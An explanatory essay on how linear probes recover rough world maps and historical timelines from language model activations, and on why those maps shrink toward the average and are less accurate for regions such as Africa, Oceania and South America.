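# Distortions in language models' internal maps of geography and time

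## How a map is read out of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After training on an enormous body of writing, it can usually answer questions such as which country Lima is in or roughly when Cleopatra died. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for this information inside the model instead of in its answers. They ran tens of thousands of names of places and people through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the numbers that the models computed for each name. They then fitted a simple formula to convert those numbers into latitudes, longitudes and dates. Plotted, the formula's outputs look like a rough map of the world or timeline of history, although the models were trained only on text.

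These recovered maps and timelines contain *distortions*, which are systematic differences from the true picture rather than random scatter. Some regions appear in the wrong place or blur into their neighbours, and distant years bunch together. Distortions can come from the text, the model, or the formula that the researchers fit. The formula distorts the maps and timelines even when the model contains no error, so we consider it first.

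### From a name to a list of numbers

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training consists of one task, predicting each token in the text from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens. The model isn't trained specifically to predict latitudes, but text about Los Angeles tends to continue differently from text about Lagos, so a model predicts better if its internal state differs between the two.

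A language model passes the incoming tokens through a stack of layers to make its prediction. Each token enters as a fixed list of numbers, and each layer updates the list, partly by mixing in information from the tokens before it. The list that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an *activation*. It holds 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

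"Los Angeles" is at least two tokens long, so every layer holds more than one activation for it. Researchers use the one at the last token, because these models process text strictly from left to right and only that activation can depend on the whole name. The activation at "Los" would be the same if the next word were "Alamos". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) counted tokens for Pythia, a family of openly released research models, and found that 97% of the names had more than one, with a median of three. In the lowest layers, the last token's activation therefore usually describes a fragment of a word, and later layers have to assemble the name. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate formula at every layer, and their best-known maps come from layer 50 of the largest model. They also changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the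 last token would not simply be the name of a state.

### Fitting and testing the probe

The formula, called a *linear probe*, predicts latitude by multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation by a separate weight and adding the results. Predicting longitude uses a second set of weights, and predicting a person's year of death uses a third.

Finding the weights requires names whose positions the researchers already know. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia, and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They set roughly one name in five aside for testing. On the rest they chose the weights by ridge regression:

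$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

*A* is a table of activations, with one row for each name and one column for each number in the activation. *Y* holds the true values, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for the year. *W* holds the weights, so *AW* is the table of predictions. The double bars with the small 2 mean "square every entry and add them up", so the first term is the total squared error. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly. "Arg min" means the *W* that makes the whole sum as small as possible, and the hat marks that *W*. The right-hand side is the solution, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped, *I* is a square table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means matrix inversion, the counterpart of division.

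The probe needs a penalty because it has thousands of weights to set and many columns of *A* carry nearly the same information, so very different sets of weights fit the known names about equally well. Without a penalty, the procedure can settle on huge weights that offset one another and fit chance patterns in the sample. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains that adding λ along the diagonal on the formula's right-hand side makes an unstable inversion stable but introduces some bias. Gurnee and Tegmark set λ by leave-one-out testing, which scores each candidate value by how well the probe predicts a single name when fitted to all the others.

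Once the probe's weights are fixed, the researchers run the names they held out of the fitting through the same model and apply the probe to the resulting activations. The recovered map is a plot of the probe's predictions, with predicted longitude on the horizontal axis and predicted latitude on the vertical axis. Each dot is one place, usually coloured by the continent where it really lies.

### Scoring the result

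The usual score is *R²*, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the squared gaps between each true value *y* and its prediction *ŷ*, and the bottom is the same sum with the average *ȳ* in place of the prediction. Perfect predictions give a score of 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. On unseen names, the score can drop below 0 if the predictions do worse than guessing the average.

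Barenholtz predicted year of death for unseen historical figures from the smallest Llama-2 model with an R² of 0.78. This is less accurate than it sounds because R² measures squared variation. The predictions leave 22% of that variation unexplained, and the square root of 0.22 is 0.47, so a typical error is still almost half as large as a typical person's distance from the average date.

The same R² can be stronger evidence on one dataset than on another. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tried to predict the same coordinates and dates from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name and no language model. This method reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.60 for historical figures. Endings such as "-shire" or "-stan" reveal a lot about where a place is. Garg proposes treating the spelling score as a floor and measuring how much of the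 gap between that floor and a perfect score of 1 the probe closes. The Llama-2 probes close 70 to 77% of the gap for world places, so the activations hold a lot of information that spelling does not. For places within New York City, the published probe scores are below the spelling floor or within its margin of error.

### Why the fit pulls everything towards the average

Leave the penalty out for a moment and suppose that the probe also has an *intercept*, a constant added to every prediction. This is ordinary least squares. Its errors have no correlation with its predictions. If they had any, rescaling the predictions would shrink the errors further, and the fit would not have been the best one. It follows that the covariance of predictions and true values (a measure of how far the two vary together) equals the variance of the predictions. Now draw the best straight line through a chart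 with true values along the bottom and predictions up the side. Its slope is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = R^2$$

A faithful timeline would have a slope of 1 for predicted against true dates, but a least-squares timeline has a slope equal to its R², which is below 1 whenever the activations don't completely determine the date. Lee and Chen (2026) explain in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* that, as a result, the average prediction for items with true value *y* is the overall average plus R² times (*y* minus that average).

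With an R² of 0.78, a person who died 1,000 years before the average date appears, on average, about 780 years before it. If the average were the year 1400, someone who died in 400 would appear around 620 and someone who died in 1900 around 1790, both closer to the average. Likewise, with an R² of 0.88 for latitude, a place 50 degrees from the average latitude appears about 44 degrees from it.

This shrinkage does not require a mistake in the model. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019), which found the same effect in its predictions for galaxies, explains it by splitting the true values into a part that varies with the inputs and a part that does not. A predictor can recover only the first part, so its outputs lie nearer the middle than the true values do. The predictions are still right on average for people given the same predicted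 date. Those whom the probe dates to about 620 have true dates that average about 620. The shrinkage appears only when a reader starts from the true dates and checks where the probe puts them, as readers do when they compare a recovered map with an atlas.

Lee and Chen's formula is exact for the population that the fit describes, and the slope equals R² exactly on the fitted names. On unseen names the match is approximate. Barenholtz's 0.78 comes from unseen names and a ridge fit, so 780 is an estimate for Barenholtz's figures, though such estimates tend to be decent. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, which predicted the ages of people between 7 and 20 from brain scans, predictions for participants outside the fitted data had an R² of 0.76 and a slope of 0.77. Using a more complex probe doesn't remove the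 pull towards the mean either. In *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, Lee and Chen (2024) simulated data and fitted four standard methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. All four pulled predictions towards the mean, more strongly on new data than on the data used for fitting.

The ridge penalty adds to the pull. Hastie shows how by breaking the activations into independent directions of variation, some strong and some weak. In each direction the penalty multiplies the fitted values by

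$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + \lambda}$$

where *d*² measures how strongly the names vary along that direction. If *d*² is nine times λ, the probe keeps 90% of what it would otherwise have predicted from that direction. If the two are equal it keeps half. The penalty therefore flattens weak directions most, and if the differences between neighbouring towns happen to lie in weak directions, the towns will run together on the map even though the activations tell them apart. On the fitted names the penalty also pushes the slope below R². A direction kept at one half contributes half its share of the variation to the slope but three quarters of it to R².

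The point that predictions shrink towards depends on how researchers treat the intercept. Hastie notes that statisticians normally leave it out of the penalty, which makes the centre the average location of the places used in the fit. The formula that Gurnee and Tegmark print has no intercept, so unless something in the activations served as one, a heavy penalty would pull every place towards latitude 0, longitude 0, in the sea off West Africa. This seems to make little difference in practice, since Barenholtz fitted an intercept and got within 0.01 of their scores. The average also depends on which places are on the list, so a different list would squeeze the same model's map towards a different centre. Gurnee and Tegmark drew their list from English Wikipedia and warn that it leans towards the English-speaking world. Of the places that Barenholtz sorted by continent, 9,614 were in Europe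 and only 2,406 in Africa.

Dividing every prediction's distance from the average by 0.78 stretches the map back out and restores a slope of 1, but it also magnifies the scatter, raising the unexplained share of the variation from 22% to about 28%. Another option is to look only at the order of the dots, which an even squeeze doesn't change. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) does this without a fitted probe. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models return as a summary of a text. The method takes a few early and a few late texts, subtracts one group's embeddings from the other's to get an axis, and ranks further texts by how closely their embeddings line up with it. Because this doesn't involve regression, it avoids regression's shrinkage. A ranking has no scale, however, so it can show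 that one speech came before another but not whether the model packs two centuries into the space of one.

So a timeline that shrinks evenly, by about as much as its R² predicts, is not evidence of compression inside the model. Some uneven shrinkage may not be evidence of it either, because names shift further towards the middle when the activations contain less information about them. Only the distortion that remains after accounting for both effects might reflect something in the model or its training text, and it can be interpreted in three ways.

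On the *misrepresentation reading*, the model has a map of the world, and the map is partly wrong.

On the *text-mirror reading*, the internal structure accurately represents patterns in text, such as which words tend to appear together, and the skew is in the text itself.

On the *no-map reading*, the model stores only labels and associations, such as which country a place belongs to, and the map comes from the probe, which learns each label's position from the researchers' coordinates.

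## The maps and timelines recovered so far

Before Gurnee and Tegmark, the maps that researchers recovered from language models were poor. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, plus GPT-2, all small by later standards. They also tested Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people and 249 countries and territories. For the language models, they put each name into short sentences such as "She moved to X", averaged the activations from the last four layers, and fitted probes to predict the coordinates.

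As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the places, fitted the probes again, and measured how much smaller the error was with the true coordinates. For cities, a linear probe on the larger BERT model cut the error by 56%, compared with 50% for Word2Vec, and the other four models did worse than Word2Vec. When the probe was a small neural network, Word2Vec did better than all five models, with a 67% reduction compared with 59% for the larger BERT. Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 km. The probes were fairly good at identifying a place's continent but not at locating it more precisely.

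The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones. Liétard and colleagues took this as a sign that text contains more geographic information than these models had learned. Gurnee and Tegmark also attributed the models' weak results to their size. They reported that the largest of these models had 345 million parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), while the largest Llama-2 had about 200 times as many.

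### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark's study and the models it tested are now three years old, but much of the later work reuses the study's data. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six lists of names and tested two existing families of models on them: Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Pythia at six sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion.

The world list contains towns, natural features and structures whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. The United States list adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York City list has schools, churches, bridges and public housing from the city's open data. The timelines use up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade, along with songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. All the buildings in a complex, and all the works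 by one creator, were kept together in either the fitting set or the testing set, so that a probe could not date one Queen song by recognising another.

The table gives R² on the held-out names for linear probes 60% of the way up each Llama-2 model. It also gives the score Garg got from the spelling of the names alone.

| List | Names | Spelling alone | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
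| World places | 39,585 | 0.61 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.46 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.33 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.16 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.45 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

These numbers are reliable as measurements. Garg checked that the names matched the originals on all 186,669 rows, then reran one of the probes and got 0.218, close to the 0.219 that Gurnee and Tegmark published.

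The world map scores highest but is still coarse. Barenholtz found that half of the predictions from the smallest Llama-2 model for about 6,000 of the held-out places were more than 760 km off.

Comparing each timeline with its spelling score changes which one looks best. The largest model closes 86% of the gap above the spelling score for songs, films and books, compared with 58% for historical figures and 54% for headlines. Garg suggests that the spelling score for songs, films and books is so low because the data split separates creators, so clues from one artist's titles don't help with another's. The spelling score is also less precise for this list, but its margin of error changes the 86% by only a point or two.

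New York City is the clear failure. Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score because most of the places are obscure. They noted that the largest model improved more on this list than on the other maps, and took this as a hint that big enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. Garg suggests that larger models may simply make better use of the borough names and numbers in the place names. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

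Newer models don't obviously do better inside cities. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction, giving models a location in Los Angeles or London and asking them to describe the area. They compared the answers with text from real Airbnb listings. Without extra training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored below a listing picked at random, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly above one. I'd be careful with this result.

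The scoring rewards similar wording, which gives a random listing an advantage because it is written like a listing. A model could therefore score lower than a random listing and still contain some information about the neighbourhood.

### What raises and lowers the score

On every list, R² rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits with names reaching the model in fragments that the early layers have to combine, and with earlier research on how models recall facts, which traced much of this recall to early and middle layers at the last token of a name. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B with a different kind of probe, on US places and on songs, films and books.

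Larger models did better on all six lists. The gain from the smallest Llama-2 to the largest was 0.03 for world places and 0.18 for headlines. Pythia models scored well below Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text (300 billion tokens, about a seventh of Llama-2's). They didn't test this, and the two families differ in other ways too. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) fitted the same type of probe to a wider range of model sizes, using nearly the same world list, and larger models again held more geographic information.

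Gurnee and Tegmark also replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network of 256 units, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. Across the 18 combinations of model and list, the network never raised R² by more than 0.02, and in half of them it did worse. A weighted sum therefore recovers nearly all the information about latitude, longitude and dates that this network could recover from the activations.

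Latitude and longitude may not be the model's own coordinates. Modell's probe searches for the functions of place or date that a weighted sum of activations can predict best, rather than starting from a fixed target, and it found many. For US places, the best one was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. After Modell rotated the functions to make them simpler, many picked out single states, and the ones for dates picked out single decades. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's guess that models place things relative to a mesh of reference points, but it would also fit a model that stores only labels.

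Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting questions such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the names barely changed the scores. They think this is because a model reading from left to right has to be ready for any continuation, so it computes the location whether or not anyone has asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount. Writing names in capitals also lowered them, probably because it makes the name harder to assemble from its tokens, but the drop was smaller. For headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got better scores by adding a full stop and reading the activation there instead of at the last word.

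They also checked whether one probe works for different kinds of things, since a latitude probe could be adding up two unrelated signals, one for cities and another for lakes and mountains. They fitted the probe without one kind of place, then tested it on that kind. They scored the results with *proximity error*. For each place tested, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The measure accounts for how crowded a region is, so an error of 500 km matters more on the US East Coast than in Siberia.

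With the largest model, leaving one kind of place out of the probe's training data raised the error on the world list from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of what the probe learned carried over to the kind left out. For historical figures, leaving out an occupation made no difference.

For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, and for headlines it rose from 0.144 to 0.219. The songs, films and books stayed mostly in the right order, which suggests that the probe shifted a whole category earlier or later because typical dates differ between categories.

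A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise a lot. To limit this, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most, and fitted probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions, rose much faster than R². They concluded that place and time are among the main ways the activations differ, and that the extra weights convert the model's own scale into degrees and years.

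Part of this gap arises because R² in a least-squares fit is the square of the ordinary correlation between predictions and true values, so a correlation of 0.8 gives an R² of only 0.64. A rough sorting into continents would also get much of the order right but the coordinates wrong. The result shows that coarse geography is prominent in the activations, but it's weaker evidence for a finer map.

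### Flat map or globe

All of these maps use latitude and longitude as the target, which causes a problem in the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west. Fiji and Samoa are a little over 1,000 km apart, but because they lie on either side of this jump, their longitudes differ by about 350 degrees. If a probe puts them side by side, the fitting procedure counts at least one of them as wrong by a large part of the map's width. Degrees of longitude also get narrower towards the poles. At 60 degrees north they are half as wide as at the equator, so an east–west error of 100 km is twice as many degrees as it would be at the equator, and four times the squared error.

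Three-dimensional coordinates avoid both problems. For a place at latitude φ and longitude θ, on a globe with a radius of 1, they are

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\theta, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

and Fiji and Samoa are neighbours again. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted a probe to these three numbers using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. On held-out places, the average distance between the true and predicted positions, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km).

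That figure leaves out the hardest cases. Before fitting the probe, jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't identify which country they were in. The usual pull towards the average also tends to put predictions below the globe's surface, because the average position of places spread over a globe is somewhere inside it. The published pictures don't show how far below, because they enlarge the predicted globe by half to make it easier to see.

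A good fit to a globe doesn't show that the model contains one, because other shapes may fit too. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) fitted probes for 36 sets of concepts, such as the months of the year, in eight models. Two sets got their shape from the way the text was cut into tokens. Of the other 34, 27 had probes that worked in all eight models. However, targets with the wrong shape were often almost as easy to predict as the right ones. To show that a globe fits the activations best, researchers would have to compare it with other shapes on the same model and places.

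Feuerstein and colleagues tested whether a language model represents longitude as continuous across the Pacific. They split the world's cities into three arcs and used embeddings from a Google model to rank the cities in each. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The arc from Tokyo east to Manhattan, which crosses the jump in longitude, scored 0.85, better than Manhattan to Budapest (0.79) or Budapest to Tokyo (0.45). They think the model may represent longitude as a circle. But scoring each arc separately doesn't test whether the arcs connect to form a circle, and every city's name included its country, which reveals much of the order.

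### Newer models

Much of the detailed checking, including Garg's and Modell's, still uses Llama-2. Studies of newer models have mostly been smaller or have addressed different questions.

The broadest study, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), probed 17 models from five families, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, and recovered a rough world map from every one. R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, and shuffling the coordinates reduced it to about zero. These scores are well below those for Llama-2, and they don't clearly rise with model size. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.58 and 0.45.

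This probably reflects the test more than the models. Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities, training each probe on 36 and testing it on the other nine, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had over 30,000 places to learn from. With only nine test cities, one or two bad misses can change the score a lot. The study is good evidence that the map appears across model families, but it can't show whether newer models have better maps.

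Feuerstein and colleagues used commercial embedding models to rank US State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 by date. The best settings gave a τ above 0.8, meaning over 90% of pairs were in the right order. They then tried daily news from May 2020 to October 2025. The method ordered days well between the early and late examples that defined the axis, but was unreliable outside that range. They suspect that the axis follows changes in what the news was about rather than time in general.

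Timelines are also weaker for exact years. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) tested whether linear probes could detect from a model's activations if a person was dead in a given year, using years up to 30 before and after the death. The probes failed for both Llama and Gemma. On more general questions about dates, the correlation with the correct order fell below 0.3 within five-year windows. A timeline that looks accurate over 3,000 years can therefore be of little use for placing someone in the right decade.

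In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) used the same probe to predict where photographs were taken, on a sample balanced so that Europe and North America didn't dominate. Models trained on images alone mostly averaged an R² below 0.3, while the larger models trained on both images and text averaged above 0.4. Size doesn't explain the difference, because an image-only model with seven billion parameters did worse than a 600-million-parameter model trained on the same collection with its text.

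Prompting matters much more here than it did for place names. With no question in the input, the geographic information in Gemma 3 faded in the later layers until the probe did worse than guessing the average. When Locatelli and colleagues asked for the coordinates, the information faded much less, and Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.88 on photographs of landmarks. They suggest that the later layers drop location when it isn't relevant to the text the model is about to generate.

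## Misplaced and blurred regions

Recovered world maps are most accurate around the latitudes of Europe and North America and least accurate in Oceania, South Asia and South America. The most detailed measurements come from Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. They fitted ridge probes to six families of models that generate text from left to right, including Pythia and Llama-2, and to five families of encoders, including BERT, which read a whole sentence at once. They put each name from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list into the question "Where is X in the world?"

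The regional breakdown used Pythia because an extract of its training text, the Pile, was available and its contents could be counted. The squared error of the predicted coordinates was averaged over each continent. Larger models had lower errors on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink noticeably.

Southern places had larger errors, though this correlation slowly weakened as the models grew. Error correlated only weakly with longitude. Places in countries named frequently in the training text had smaller errors, but this correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it wasn't statistically significant. This result is based on a count of 15 million mentions of country names in 3.5 million documents.

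A place's population had no clear relationship with its error. This doesn't conflict with the training text naming populous countries more often (a correlation of 0.52), because that correlation uses the population of whole countries, while the error result uses the population of each town.

Some of the north–south pattern would appear even if a model encoded every region equally well. Most of the listed places are in the north, so the probe's pull towards the average moves southern places further than northern ones. The pull is weaker in larger models, which could also explain why latitude matters less in them. In the Pacific, the jump in longitude at 180 degrees adds to the error. Country size also matters, because a probe that put every town at the centre of its country would be off by much more in Brazil or Australia than in Belgium.

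### Better maps with less equal errors

Godey and colleagues also measured how unevenly the error is spread, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *N* countries with errors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{N \sum_i x_i}$$

The coefficient's numerator is the sum of the differences in error between all pairs of countries, counting each pair once. Its denominator is the number of countries times their total error. The coefficient is 0 if every country has the same error and close to 1 if one country out of many has all the error. In Pythia, it rose with model size, both when calculated across countries and when calculated across continents.

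The coefficient can rise even when errors fall in every country. Suppose a small model has errors of 100 in one country and 200 in another. The difference is 100 and the total is 300, so the coefficient is 100 / (2 × 300), or 0.17. If a larger model has errors of 20 and 80, the coefficient is 60 / (2 × 100), or 0.30. It rises because the first country's error fell by 80% and the second's by only 60%. The coefficient depends on ratios, so it would have stayed the same if both errors had fallen by the same percentage.

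Squaring the errors makes the inequality look larger, because a place that is twice as far off counts four times as much. In the example, taking square roots gives errors of 10 and 14 for the small model and about 4.5 and 9 for the large one. The coefficient still rises, from 0.09 to 0.17. The gap between the countries, which shrank from 100 to 60 in squared terms, stays about the same. So "larger models are more biased" fairly describes relative error, but it doesn't mean that a larger model's map is worse for any country.

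*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar combination in image classification. The researchers tested decision models, which are language models adapted to choose among labels. On everyday photos, the openly released ones were more accurate than older models trained specifically for the task, but their errors clustered more by location. Accuracy alone can affect clustering scores, so the researchers shuffled each model's errors among the locations, recomputed the score, and subtracted the new score from the original. The same correction would be useful for recovered maps.

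### Places that the text rarely mentions

The most obvious explanation for a misplaced or blurred region is that the training text says little about it. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, studied how a word's frequency in training text relates to the numbers BERT uses to represent it. BERT computes a different list of numbers for a word each time it appears, depending on the sentence, and each list can be treated as a point in space. For each word in a sample of 500, they took ten occurrences and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten points. Frequent words tended to have larger spheres, with a correlation of 0.63 between the radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency.

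Country names follow a similar pattern. On average, the spheres for African and Central American countries had 85% of the radius of those for North American countries. Zhou and colleagues also compared countries by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The United States had a similarity of at least 0.7 with only one other country. Canada had six such matches, Germany 19, Kenya 31 and Algeria 37. The trend held when they put every country into the same sentences, such as one about visiting the country and trying the local food, so it isn't just a result of newspapers and encyclopedias discussing some countries in more varied contexts.

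This could blur a recovered map, because the ridge penalty tends to merge places whose activations differ only slightly. But Zhou and colleagues didn't fit a map, so their result shows how blurring could happen but doesn't measure its extent.

Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024) made similar comparisons for more models, including Llama 3, in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*. They tested whether cities that are close on the ground also have similar embeddings, using the 50 largest cities on each continent. In Llama 3, ground distance accounted for 27% of the variation in Asia, 18% in Europe, and 8% in both Africa and North America. Since North America scored as low as Africa, poor coverage alone does not seem to explain the low scores.

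They also built an index of distortion:

$$\frac{1 + D_{\text{sem}}}{1 + D_{\text{geo}}}$$

Here *D*_sem is one minus the cosine similarity of two cities' embeddings, and *D*_geo is the distance between the cities on the ground, scaled between 0 and 1. A low value means that the embeddings are closer together than the cities are. Oceania had the lowest average and Europe the highest in all eight models for which Decoupes and colleagues reported averages. They conclude that Oceania is abnormally close to the rest of the world inside these models.

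I don't think the index supports this. Remote places have a large denominator, so Oceania would score lowest even if a model represented all cities as equally similar. Oceania's average was also between 78% and 81% of Europe's in every model, from BERT to an OpenAI embedding model. The shape of the globe would produce such a steady ratio, but I would be surprised if the training of eight different models did.

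Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, collected news sentences that mention a country and sentences that don't, and found the neurons (individual computing units) that best separate the two. They then linked the countries whose neurons overlapped most. They tested GPT-2 and two small multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM. With English-language news from the United States, about half the countries were within two links of a real neighbour. The groups were mostly regional, but one contained Australia, New Zealand and Canada. These countries have a lot in common in news text but are very far apart, so the grouping is a distortion that can't be explained by the countries being rarely mentioned.

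Godey and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models represent the Global North more accurately, but the study's main evidence of favouritism comes from text the models generated. About 11.5% of the people, places and organisations in that text belonged to the United States, and the ten most common countries made up a larger share than in the news sentences. The models weren't trained on the news sentences, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they exaggerated a skew in their training text or copied it.

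Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, did compare models with a training corpus, and found that models naming a country too rarely is strongly associated with a low count for that country in the corpus. This is better evidence that rare mention matters, but it again concerns which countries a model names rather than where a probe puts them.

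### Names that point to the wrong place

A model can have plenty of information about a place and still misplace it because of its name. Decoupes and colleagues gave models the names of cities with more than 100,000 people and asked which country each was in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | North America | South America | Europe | Africa | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
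| BERT | 21 | 33 | 37 | 19 | 53 | 33 |
| Multilingual BERT | 16 | 36 | 32 | 19 | 25 | 20 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 72 | 72 | 71 | 69 | 79 | 97 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 78 | 77 | 71 | 71 | 81 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 80 | 71 | 81 | 84 | 93 |
| Number of cities | 639 | 477 | 896 | 582 | 2,289 | 30 |

Only four of the nine models that gave usable answers had their lowest score in Africa, although Decoupes and colleagues describe it as the continent that the models handle worst. BERT and Llama 2 did worst on Africa, but GPT-3.5 did ten points better on Africa than on Europe.

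North America's scores are surprisingly low for models trained mostly on English. Decoupes and colleagues traced many of the errors to cities named after European ones, such as Rome and Athens. Given only the name, the models tend to treat it as the European city. This is often a reasonable guess, but when it is wrong it adds a large error to a recovered map. Athens in Georgia and Athens in Greece are about 107 degrees of longitude apart, so confusing them adds more squared error than a hundred places each off by ten degrees.

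Ambiguous names also make it hard to test whether it matters how rarely a place is mentioned. Godey and colleagues counted mentions of countries rather than of individual places because of names like Fully, a town in Switzerland. A simple search would count every use of the English word "fully" as a mention of the town.

Newer models seem to handle shared names well when they have enough context. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on tasks with coordinates, including one that involves telling apart places with the same name. Scores on that task were between 97% and 100% in every region. So the problem is probably with names given on their own, which is how most probing studies present them. About a quarter of the names on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list include a state or province, which reduces the problem.

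Garg could predict roughly where many places are from spelling alone, but the method has to learn from the listed places where each name ending is common. An ending is a useful clue if it appears in 200 listed names, but not if it appears in only two. Spelling therefore helps less in regions with few listed places, even if their names are just as regular.

### A list with too many British railway stations

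The list of places a study uses can itself distort the map. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their world list included many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country, and warned that this could create unwanted correlations.

If most of the railway stations used to fit the probe are British, then whatever in the activations marks a place as a railway station also helps to predict a British location. The probe can learn this association, so it may place a station in India too close to Britain even though nothing is wrong with the model's information about India.

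The list also determines how much each region counts in the fit. The probe minimises the total squared error, so a change in the weights that slightly improves predictions for Europe can lower the total even if it worsens those for Africa, which has about a quarter as many places. The test names come from the same list, so poor predictions for a region with few places hardly change the overall R².

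The threshold of 5,000 Wikipedia views, by contrast, may make the regional gap look smaller than it is. English-speaking readers look up fairly obscure British villages, while a village in Bolivia probably needs to be well known to get that many views, so the list may include ordinary places in Britain but only famous ones in Bolivia. The threshold also removes many small, obscure places everywhere, which may partly explain why population showed no relationship with error.

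### How to tell the causes apart

The list is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can keep the same activations and refit the probe with equal numbers of places from each region. If the new probe puts South America in the right place, the list caused the error, because the model hasn't changed. Locatelli and colleagues balanced their sample of photographs this way, but Godey and colleagues kept the original list and split.

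To test the effect of names, researchers could compare places with unique names and places with shared names within a single country. They could also put each ambiguous name in a sentence that makes clear which place it means. Naming the country would reveal much of the answer, so the test should be whether the model places towns correctly within that country.

The effect of rare mention is the hardest to isolate, because rarely mentioned places also tend to have unfamiliar names and few neighbours on the list. A good observational test would count mentions of individual places, using software to distinguish town names like Fully from ordinary words, and then compare similarly named places in the same country. A stronger test would train two small models on the same text, but give one of them extra text about a chosen region. If the same probe places that region more accurately in one model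 than in the other, the extra text is the cause.

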